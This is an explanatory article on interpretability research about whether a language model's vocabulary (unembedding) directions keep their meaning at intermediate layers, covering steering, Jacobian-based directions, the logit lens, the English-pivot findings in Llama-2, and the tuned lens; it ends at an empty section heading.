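# Do vocabulary-space directions mean the same thing at intermediate layers of a language model?

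## Reading and writing along a token's direction

At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores using a matrix that holds one vector per token. Since 2020, researchers have also compared these vectors with the model's internal state at intermediate layers to see which words that state resembles, and added them to the state to change what the model writes. Both uses assume that the vector for "cat" represents cats at intermediate layers as well as at the end of the network. How far that holds depends on the layer, the model, and what we mean by "represents".

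### How a hidden state becomes a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a mid-sized model such as Llama 3.1 8B. At every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of it that most later work adopts: each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Write h_l for the hidden state, the value of the residual stream after layer l, and F_l for what the next layer computes from it. Then

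h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time.

After the last layer L, the model normalises the hidden state h_L by rescaling it to a standard size and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the result into one number per token, the logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each token t has an output row w_t in W_U, and its logit is the dot product of w_t with the normalised hidden state. The row's meaning at this point is therefore a matter of definition, since "cat" scores higher the further h_L points along w_cat. Writing also works, because adding a token's row to the last hidden state makes that token more likely, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes.

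No definition fixes what a token's direction means at earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) raises the concern that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with W_U.

This freedom is limited, though. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behavior. But the same rotation would apply at every layer and to W_U, so the relation between layer 10 and the output would stay the same. Addition carries an old vector forward unchanged, so "cat" moves to a new direction only if some layer moves it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found signs that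 this happens in trained models. They use the term representational drift for the change across layers in how a model represents the same feature.

### Directions from tokens, directions from activations

Output rows are the easiest source of concept directions, because W_U has one for every token and no example texts are needed. Other token-derived directions come from taking differences of rows (w_cat − w_dog) or mapping a row back to an earlier layer, as described below.

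The usual alternative is to compute a direction from hidden states. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) describe the standard method, which is to run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, average the hidden states at layer l over each set, and subtract one mean from the other. They used 500 generated texts per set. The texts without the concept can express its opposite or be whatever the model writes from an empty prompt, and the two choices give different vectors. Because the direction is measured at layer l, using it there requires no assumption about drift, but it also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts.

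### Decoding, pushing and use

The claim that w_cat "means cat" at layer l may be about decoding, pushing, or use. The decoding claim is that hidden states from passages about cats have a larger dot product with w_cat than other hidden states have. The pushing claim is that adding w_cat to h_l makes the model more likely to write "cat". The use claim is that later layers compute with the added vector as they would with the concept, so that the model answers "meow" when asked what noise the animal makes.

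How well a direction decodes a token depends on where hidden states lie, while the effect of pushing a hidden state along it depends on what the remaining layers do to that change. The best direction for decoding therefore need not be the best for pushing, and correlations between features make the two differ even at the last layer, where no computation remains. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) accordingly treats whether a direction works as a decoder and whether it works for intervention as related questions that need separate evidence. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues had similarly asked whether directions that strongly affect their lens's output also strongly affect the model's output, and whether the two outputs then change in the same way.

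*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a direction that decodes to a token but barely raises that token's probability when amplified. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into a large set of recurring directions, or features. One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary", and comparing its direction with the output rows also gives "primary" and its variants. Yet amplifying the feature hardly makes the model more likely to write "primary". At high strength, the model writes "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Later layers therefore seem to use the direction as a record of the input.

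Arad and colleagues sampled 100 random features per layer and found that those in the first half of the network mostly track input in this way, while those in the last third mostly influence output. Few features do both. Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both, which is inconvenient because much steering is done there.

The clearest test of use comes from an Anthropic paper of 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its example prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to infer "spider" on the way to "8", though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the hidden states' components along a "spider" direction and an "ant" direction at intermediate layers, and the top answer changed from "8" to "6". A swap that only pushed a word would have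 produced "ant". This one supplied a concept, and the layers that look up leg counts worked with it. (The directions were output rows carried back to the layer in question. Raw rows are a different matter.)

### What a small step does to a logit

How would one tell whether a raw output row is the right direction for pushing? Suppose someone adds a small vector d to h_l. Each later layer responds, and the last hidden state changes by some amount. To first order that amount is J d, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of h_L with respect to h_l. The logit of token t then changes by about

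w_t^T J d

The formula treats the final normalisation as linear. Normalisation divides h_L by its size and applies the gain. The formula holds the divisor fixed at its value before the step, which scales the changes in all logits by the same factor, and merges the gain into w_t. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses such directions to pass information between models, likewise multiplies the gain into each output row before carrying the row back. The exact derivative also removes the part of J d that is parallel to h_L, because normalisation cancels any change in the length of h_L.

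The expression w_t^T J d is the dot product of J^T w_t with d. For a step d of a given length, it is largest when d points in the same direction as J^T w_t, so this is the most effective direction for raising token t. Multiplying by J^T carries the output row w_t back from the end of the network to layer l. To raise "cat" relative to "dog", the most effective direction is J^T (w_cat − w_dog).

A raw row of the same length achieves a fraction of the best possible effect, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between w_t and J^T w_t. It equals one only if carrying the row back leaves its direction alone. Loosely, J has to map w_t onto itself, apart from a change of length. (Strictly it is J^T that must do so. The distinction disappears when J is symmetric, and measured Jacobians mostly are not.)

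A two-dimensional example shows how adding w_cat at an intermediate layer can raise the logit for "dog" more than the logit for "cat". Suppose w_cat = (1, 0), w_dog = (0, 1), and the remaining layers rotate every vector by 60 degrees anticlockwise. Adding w_cat at layer l changes the final vector by (0.5, 0.87), which raises the "cat" logit by 0.5 and the "dog" logit by 0.87. Adding J^T w_cat instead, which is (0.5, −0.87) and has the same length, changes the final vector by (1, 0), which raises the "cat" logit by 1 and leaves the "dog" logit unchanged.

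Reading with the raw rows also fails in the same model. The later layers will turn the hidden state (0.87, 0.5) into pure "dog". But scoring that hidden state against the raw rows gives 0.87 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", so an observer would wrongly report "cat". This way of reading is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to h_l. Belrose and colleagues describe it as setting every later layer's update to zero, which in the notation here means replacing J with the identity matrix I. The Jacobian lens instead uses J averaged over many texts, because J changes from one text to the next.

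Layers in real models do rotate vectors. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for each layer of three models on 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which indicate rotation in some plane, but that figure alone means little because almost all eigenvalues of a large random matrix are also complex. A more informative measure is the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the 64 output directions of those responses. An overlap of 1 means that the layer stretches vectors in place, while unrelated directions would give about 0.016. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was about 0.04 in the first five layers and rose to about 0.70 by layer 29. By this measure, a raw row should be a poor guide near the bottom of the network and a tolerable one near the top.

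### The skip path

And yet adding raw output rows at early layers often does raise the right word. The reason is in the first equation. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever was there before goes on to the end, and one can write

J = I + C

where C collects everything the later layers contribute in response to the step. Put the raw row in for d, and its own logit changes by |w_t|² + w_t^T C w_t. The first term is always positive and does not depend on depth. It is the effect of the skip path, the route by which a vector travels to the unembedding without passing through any layer. In the example the parts come out as follows.

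| Step added at layer l | Token | Skip path | Later layers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w_cat = (1, 0) | cat | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| | dog | 0 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| J^T w_cat = (0.5, −0.87) | cat | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| | dog | −0.87 | +0.87 | 0 |

The raw row raises the logit of "cat" through the skip path alone. The later layers respond to the row as something doglike and lower that logit. A rise in the logit of "cat" therefore doesn't show that layer l represents cats along w_cat, because a raw row can raise its token's logit from any depth even if no later layer responds to it as the concept.

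The skip path's share of a layer's Jacobian varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the layer's own contribution falls from nearly all of the Jacobian early in the network (a size ratio of 0.96) to about half late in the network (0.52). Layers can also erase what earlier ones wrote, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a vector and writing its negative.

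Large steps make the problem worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final hidden state after steering as the original state, plus the added vector times its strength, plus a remainder from the later layers. Each layer normalises its input, so the remainder stays bounded however strong the steering. As the strength increases at every position, the added vector dominates the final state, and the logits converge to those of the added vector alone, normalised and multiplied by W_U, regardless of the prompt. This holds for any direction at any layer. If the added vector is an output row, the limiting logits score that row against every output row, which will usually favour its own token. Making a model output "cat" by adding a large multiple of w_cat is therefore very weak evidence about what layer l represents.

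A steering vector can act both directly on the unembedding and through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a vector added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve the model's reasoning. Routing the vector around that layer lowered accuracy but left a direct effect on the unembedding. Letting it into the layer's MLP but not its attention preserved more than half of the gain.

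The network is still nonlinear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, warns that an added vector need not have a predictable effect just because layers add their outputs. The added vector changes the input of every later layer, and each responds nonlinearly. On this view, the architecture guarantees neither the logit lens nor steering, and both need experimental support. The formula w_t^T J d still holds because it describes only small steps on the text used to compute J.

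### Matching the size of the step

A fair comparison of two directions uses steps of equal size. Output rows, differences of means and carried-back rows have different lengths, and adding a longer vector moves the activation further, whatever its direction.

Hidden states also differ in length, and mostly grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, they grow 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base. Layers normalise their input, so what they compute depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its length (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). An added vector therefore affects the next layer mainly by turning the hidden state. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that an update that barely turns a long hidden state can substantially turn a short one.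 For example, a step of length 2 at right angles to a hidden state of length 10 turns it by 11 degrees, but the same step turns a hidden state 4.3 times as long by less than 3 degrees.

The common remedy is to set the step to a fixed fraction of the local hidden state's length. This makes comparisons between two directions at one layer fair, but it complicates comparisons between layers. A step sized for a short early hidden state keeps its original length along the skip path, so it is small relative to the long hidden state at the end. This may account for some of a raw row's weakness at early layers, so drift need not explain all of it.

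Comparing directions at a single steering strength can be misleading even when their vectors have the same length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that most tokens' probabilities first rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, and they saw the same pattern in eleven real models. At any one strength, one direction may be at its peak effect and another well past it, so testing a range of strengths is safer.

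Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, compared steering vectors of equal length in GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters that they had connected to an image encoder. They showed it pictures of dogs and, at the tokens that covered the dog, added a vector one fifth as long as the average hidden state there. With the "cat" row carried back through an averaged Jacobian, "cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases. With the raw "cat" row, a random vector or, more surprisingly, the difference between mean activations for cats and dogs, this happened in at most one case. The steered model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, which suggests that steering replaced the animal and left most of the picture unchanged.

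The raw row was at a particular disadvantage in this experiment. The skip path runs within a single token position, and the answer comes at a later position than the image. Only attention can carry information between them, so the identity term in J drops out and adding the row doesn't directly raise the token's logit at the answer position. Its effect depends on how later layers use it, and in GLM-5.2 the row had almost no effect. Carried-back rows don't always work either. In three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, they changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength, although Lee and colleagues report that the same directions could still be used for reading.

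## The logit lens on GPT-2 and the models where it failed

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. The post examined the largest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 entries. It applied W_U to normalised hidden states from throughout the network and listed the top-scoring tokens from the vocabulary of 50,257. It left out the normalisation's learned gain, which later versions of the logit lens usually include. A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

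### Early guesses, vanishing inputs

The main test text was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Readouts from the first layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the network they were mostly decent guesses. After "an aut", some layers gave "oreceptor" before the final prediction, "oregressive". After "model with 175", some layers gave "million", and the final prediction was a comma (the abstract has "billion"). The post also tracked the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. By the middle layers that token was usually among the leading candidates, though not always first.

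After a single layer, the readout was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late layers the output.

An addendum to the post reported a smaller jump after the first layer when closeness was measured from the input's side. The post had used KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and gives different answers depending on which comes first. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens. How its rank changed across layers depended on context, and differed greatly among three commas in one passage.

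One test sentence used the word "plasma" twice, in nearly identical phrases. At its first occurrence, the word stayed unusually visible through the layers. Where the model had to predict the second occurrence, "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers, even though the model predicted it correctly. Attention may not yet have brought the word over from the earlier position, or the hidden state may already have held it along some direction other than its output row, and the lens can't distinguish between these possibilities.

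### Why it works at all

As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer, compute exactly the same predictions, and produce gibberish through the lens. The post gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. One is the residual stream, which keeps old directions by default. The other is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights during training, which favours many small changes over one large one. (If ten layers each contribute 1, the penalty is 10. If one layer contributes 10, it is 100.)

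Both reasons predict gradual change, so neither explains why the input vanishes after one layer. A commenter suggested that the change is abrupt because the input embedding, the vector the model starts from, depends on one token, while the first layer can draw on hundreds of tokens of context. nostalgebraist had considered a related idea, that a token's embedding also serves as a guess about what usually follows it. If so, the earliest readouts should look like guesses made without context, but just as often they were oddities like "Garland".

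Later experiments on Pythia 6.9B are consistent with one large change followed by many small ones. Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the model's 32 layers in turn. Skipping the first made its predictions much worse, while skipping any other made almost no difference. They also compared each layer's update with the gradient of the prediction loss. At every layer, the update pointed towards lower loss at least 95% of the time, but with cosines no larger than 0.05. The layers therefore do improve the prediction, but most of each update lies in other directions.

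### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. These included GPT-Neo, a family of open models built along the lines of GPT-3. On GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues report, the lens failed to extract useful information. nostalgebraist's repair was to keep the last layer and skip only the layers in between:

logits = W_U norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l))

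Here F_(L−1) is what the last layer computes, applied to a hidden state from much earlier in the network. Keeping the last layer would help most if directions stayed stable through the network and only that layer changed them. It was only partly successful, since readouts from GPT-Neo-2.7B remained uninterpretable before layer 21 of 32.

The repair also means that a token no longer has a fixed direction whose dot product with the normalised h_l gives its logit, because the lens now includes the last layer, which is nonlinear. The logit lens is of interest here because it assumes that such directions exist.

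The hidden states did contain usable predictions, since the tuned lens, which fits an affine map for each layer before applying W_U, recovered plausible continuations from the same early layers of GPT-Neo. The rows of W_U, applied directly, were the wrong directions for reading them. Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is systematically biased towards some tokens over others, even where its output looks sensible.

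The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top readout was often the input token. At "sat" in "the cat sat", for example, the top readout would be "sat" rather than a prediction such as "on". In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens gave the input token very high probability at many layers and positions. In GPT-2, by contrast, the readouts almost never resembled the input.

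### How a shared matrix could produce echoes

One possible cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the last hidden state into logits. The vector that enters the network for token t is then that token's row of the matrix, w_t (plus, in GPT-2, a vector for the position). Applying the logit lens at that point gives each token s the logit w_s · w_t. If the rows have similar lengths and point in different directions, t gets the highest logit.

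Now let u_l be the sum of everything that later steps have added by layer l. Ignoring normalisation, the input token's logit is

w_t · h_l = |w_t|² + w_t · u_l

The first term is again the skip path, now carrying the input. It keeps the input token near the top of the ranking until the layers cancel w_t or add enough along other tokens' rows to outweigh it. The layers must do one or the other by the end of the model, unless the next token in the text is the same as the input token. In an untied model, the first term becomes w_t · e_t, where e_t is a separately learned input vector, and may be small or negative.

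GPT-2 ties its matrices. A commenter doubted this because a popular software library gives the two matrices separate names, but nostalgebraist confirmed it from OpenAI's code. Tying alone can't explain the echoes, because in GPT-2 the input token is no longer the top-ranked token after one layer. For tying to be part of the explanation, the models would also have to differ in how soon they overwrite the input vector, and BLOOM and OPT-125M would have to tie their matrices too. Belrose and colleagues describe the echoes but don't identify a cause.

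Whatever the cause in those two models, tying changes what a direction means between layers: at the bottom of a tied model, w_sat means that the *current* token is "sat", while at the top it means that the *next* token is "sat". An echo of the current token can therefore be an accurate reading of the hidden state but a wrong prediction.

### English in the middle of Llama-2

The best-known use of the logit lens is in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training data was about 90% English. Each prompt had one obvious next word. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate as "花". Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. For the Chinese tests, the researchers chose words that were single tokens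 in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probabilities of both versions directly from the lens at every layer.

On translation and gap-filling, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose sharply in the last five layers. The pattern was less clear on repetition, where the correct Chinese word rose alongside its English counterpart or even ahead of it.

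It would be easy to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English, works there, and translates back. Wendler and colleagues resisted that reading, partly because of a second measurement, which they called token energy. For a hidden state h it is

E(h)² = (mean over tokens t of cos²(h, w_t)) / (mean over pairs s, t of cos²(w_s, w_t))

The numerator measures how closely h lines up with output rows in general. The denominator does the same for the rows themselves, so that a typical output row scores about 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the three phases on the translation task were:

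| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Favoured language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | about 14 bits (nearly uniform) | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rising to 30% | Chinese |

On this account, the model first builds up a representation of the input. In the second phase, its hidden states lie in a "concept space" that is closer to English output rows than to Chinese ones because of the training data. These states also contain much information that has little effect on the logits, such as context and the target language. In the last phase, the model turns the concept into a word in the target language. If there is a pivot, it is a set of concepts biased toward English.

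The 20% token energy is evidence that much of the middle hidden state lies along directions that matter little for the next token if decoded immediately, though later layers may still use them. It isn't the fraction of the hidden state that affects the logits, because W_U has full rank in Llama-2 and every direction therefore changes some logit, if only slightly. Even the final hidden states reach only 30%. Token energy is also an average over all 32,000 tokens, so a hidden state can line up with a few rows of W_U, as the low entropy in the middle phase suggests, and still have low token energy.

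The top token's language also isn't necessarily the language of the computation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that translations and near-synonyms have separate output rows. Comparing tokens can therefore miss what predictions of "flower" and "花" share. When a hidden state encodes the concept of a flower, some word has to score highest, and a slight bias towards English is enough to make it "flower".

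### What later work found

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, 2026) tested how much the English found in hidden states depends on the lens. They read the same hidden states with the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model that identifies which language's cluster each state falls into. The logit lens leaned most towards English, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. The difference was especially large in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1.

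The tuned lens, however, is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it may turn an English intermediate state into the Chinese word the model eventually outputs. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason. The cluster method doesn't settle the question either, because a hidden state can lie close to the hidden states of French texts while its largest dot products are with the unembedding rows of English tokens.

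The English signal also varies between models. When Bayazit and colleagues tested translation between non-English languages, the signal was strong in Llama-2-7B, weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, falling as the models' multilingual ability rose. The original result therefore looks more specific to Llama-2 and models trained like it than typical of multilingual models. But the comparison included no interventions, so it can't show which of the three readings, if any, reflects what later layers use.

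Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another and lets the remaining layers continue. They copied from a translation prompt on which the model did well (the donor) into one on which it did badly (the recipient), replacing only the hidden state at the prompt's last token. In Gemma-3-4B, when the donor prompt asked for English, copying had little effect until around layer 15, but by layer 16 it switched much of the output to English. A donor with unrelated content worked just as well, and so did adding the difference between the mean hidden states of the donor and recipient runs, so the effect didn't depend on any particular sentence.

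Content followed one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying the state from the same question in a language the model handled well gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question left accuracy near chance. The choice of a specific non-English target language took effect only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models and report that logit lens results are broadly consistent with it.

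This is better evidence for an early English signal than readouts alone, because the remaining layers used the signal. But it doesn't establish that the model works in English. The donors in the layer-16 test had been instructed to produce English, so the test shows how early the choice of English can take effect. It doesn't by itself show that a French-to-Chinese translation passes through the same state.

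### From a readout to an intervention

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit lens as showing what information a hidden state contains, but not what the model will output or which information it uses. The top token at one layer may disappear at later layers, and information that later layers depend on may never reach the top of the token ranking. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly calls logit-lens readouts "representational rather than causal evidence" and pairs them with interventions.

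A high logit shows only that the hidden state aligns with an output row. The results for BLOOM and OPT-125M show that the logit alone is not enough to tell whether that alignment represents the concept, a prediction or the input token. A low logit is even weaker evidence of what the hidden state contains, since the early layers of GPT-Neo held predictions that could not be read with the output rows.

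In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the top readout from a hidden state didn't predict the effect of copying that state into another prompt. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the readout at "Tower" after layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied the hidden state into a prompt asking which city the Colosseum is in, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Because they copied the entire hidden state, the result doesn't show that the component along the "Paris" row caused the change. Testing that would require changing the component alone.

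In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) made narrower edits of this kind and found that output rows work well for pushing a word at the answer position but poorly for replacing a fact at an earlier one. They also edited concepts they had located with the Jacobian lens. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the lens showed "Texas" in Gemma-3-4B both at "Dallas" and at the final position, just before "Austin" appeared there. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across similar questions, swapping the state or country at the city's name redirected the answer in up to 92–98% of cases. The state or country was just as readable at the final position, but the model wasn't using it there.

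## The tuned lens and the measurement of drift between layers

When the logit lens fails on a model like GPT-Neo, the output rows may be the wrong directions for reading its early layers, or the hidden states may just be off-centre or dominated by a few very large entries. Belrose and colleagues were the first to try to measure these effects systematically. They also intervened on models to test whether their tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model.

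### Bias and outlier dimensions

To measure the logit lens's bias towards some tokens, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gives each token over all positions in a large sample of text, and did the same for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would produce the same averages, even if it were wrong at individual positions. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was about 4 to 5 bits, even though the lens in this test included the last layer, as in nostalgebraist's repair. A divergence of 4 bits means that tokens typically get a sixteenth of the probability they should have. By comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, is 0.0068 bits.

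A bias this large makes it hard to treat the readouts at successive layers as a belief that the model revises. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next revision, but anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict which tokens will lose probability by the final layer.

Bias alone isn't evidence that directions change, though. The logit lens leaves out the later layers' updates. If those updates average far from zero, h_l lacks a constant vector that the last hidden state has. Adding that vector to h_l would correct the bias without changing any token's direction.

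Outlier dimensions, the few entries of the hidden state that vary far more than the rest, are another problem because they are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. A lens that relies on outliers being present or absent may predict badly at such layers even if the direction for every word is unchanged.

These outliers may be what later papers call massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes these as single entries 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than is typical for their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in only two entries of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An entry that is very large at two positions and ordinary everywhere else has a very high variance, regardless of how much it contributes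 to predicting the next word. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge at one layer and that the hidden state at the affected token keeps nearly the same direction after that. This would fit the sudden change at layer 4 of Pythia 12B.

### Covariance across layers

To look for changes beyond the outliers, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix C_l of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B. It records how strongly each pair of entries varies together. They compared layers l and m by a cosine:

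sim(l, m) = ⟨C_l, C_m⟩ / (|C_l| |C_m|)

Here ⟨C_l, C_m⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. Dividing by the matrices' norms removes the effect of hidden states growing with depth. The two outlier dimensions dominate the result unless they are removed. Once they are, similarity falls smoothly as the layers get further apart. The covariance at the last layer often differs sharply from those at earlier layers.

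The similarity between layers' covariance matrices can fall even if every concept keeps a fixed direction, because a model may represent different concepts at different depths. In the two-dimensional model from earlier, suppose hidden states vary only along w_cat = (1, 0), and later layers turn that direction into (0.5, 0.87). The similarity is then the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the later layers erased the cat component and added information about the weather along (0.5, 0.87), even though no concept would have changed direction. The measure can also miss drift, since a rotation leaves the covariance unchanged if hidden states vary equally in all directions.

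### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens adds a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer, together called the translator:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

*Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the released code, explains that representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. An affine map can undo these changes if they are the same for every text.

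Training leaves the model and W_U fixed and adjusts only the translator, to minimise

E[KL(p_final ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l))]

where p_final is the model's final prediction and the average runs over tokens of text. Belrose and colleagues used the model's prediction as the target, rather than the actual next token, so that the lens would have no incentive to learn things that the model hasn't learned. It does have an incentive to guess what the remaining layers will conclude, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it tends to show the final answer and miss intermediate concepts.

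Each translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

The translator implies a separate direction for each token at each layer. Holding the normalisation's divisor fixed and merging its gain into w_t, as before, the tuned lens's logit for token t is, up to scale,

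w_t · (A_l h_l + b_l) = (A_l^T w_t) · h_l + w_t · b_l

The last term is the same for every text. The other term is a dot product with A_l^T w_t, so A_l^T w_t replaces w_t as the direction for reading token t at layer l.

This has the same form as J^T w_t, the most effective direction for pushing. In the two-dimensional model, a well-trained A_l would be the same 60-degree rotation as the later layers, so both directions for "cat" would be (0.5, −0.87). The hidden state (0.87, 0.5), which the logit lens wrongly decoded as "cat", would now score 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog".

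In real models, a direction can affect the tuned lens's prediction differently from the model's output, because training fits the translator A_l only to predict the output from h_l, and a correlation is enough for that. Suppose a hidden state encodes that the text is a recipe, and later attention layers copy the word "butter" from an earlier line. The translator can learn to raise the probability of "butter" whenever the recipe component is present, because the component and the word occur together in the training text. Adding more of that component might not make any attention head copy "butter".

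### Better predictions, and where they come from

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did at every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B and the related Pythia models of all sizes, and it had much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found the same advantage in Mamba and RWKV, which have a residual stream but use recurrence instead of attention. At Mamba's earliest layers, even the tuned lens returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to weight tying, which makes tying a more plausible cause of the echoes in BLOOM and OPT-125M.

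The tuned lens's better predictions could come from b_l alone, so they don't establish that the output rows were the wrong directions. The gain apparently does come from b_l alone in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where *Verbalizable Representations* found that A_l^T w_t and w_t had a cosine of about 0.9. Removing b_l made the tuned lens's output almost identical to the logit lens's. The paper concludes that the tuned lens ignores its input in these layers.

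This does not show that raw rows are the right directions in those layers, because none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts there. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) also points out that weight decay in the released code pulls the map towards the identity. If training finds little to correct, the map will stay close to the identity, where it started.

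*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a more limited correction, with a diagonal A_l that can scale each entry of the hidden state but can't rotate the state. The paper studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its hidden states. On most of the six models tested, the diagonal lens made these tasks slightly *less* readable among the top ten tokens than the logit lens did. The paper argues that using such a conservative lens makes this failure a stronger negative result. If anything, the result looks weaker, because if drift consists largely of rotation, a lens that can't rotate would fail whether or not the information was there.

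To measure how much drift a translator removes, one can compare the covariances again after translation. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) does this for weather-forecasting networks.

### Using a translator at the wrong layer

Belrose and colleagues then applied each Pythia 12B translator at layers it wasn't trained for. The transfer penalty from layer l to layer m is the rise in prediction loss when the translator trained for l decodes hidden states from m. Penalties were low overall, and lowest between neighbouring layers.

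Testing a translator on another layer is more informative about token directions than comparing covariances. If the translator from layer 20 still works at layer 21, then A_20^T w_t is still a usable direction for reading token t there. The reading directions therefore seem to change gradually across layers.

Transfer penalties and covariance similarity had a rank correlation of −0.78, so translators tended to transfer worse between layers with less similar covariances. We would expect this if both measures track the same drift. But both also change with the distance between layers, which would make them correlated to some extent anyway.

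The penalty was larger for moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than for the reverse. Some of the measured penalty therefore comes from the outliers, which need not involve any word's direction.

Fine-tuning moves these directions much less than depth does. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and used them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the LLaMA translators' predictions diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself. On chat data, the difference was not significant.

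### Does the model depend on the same directions?

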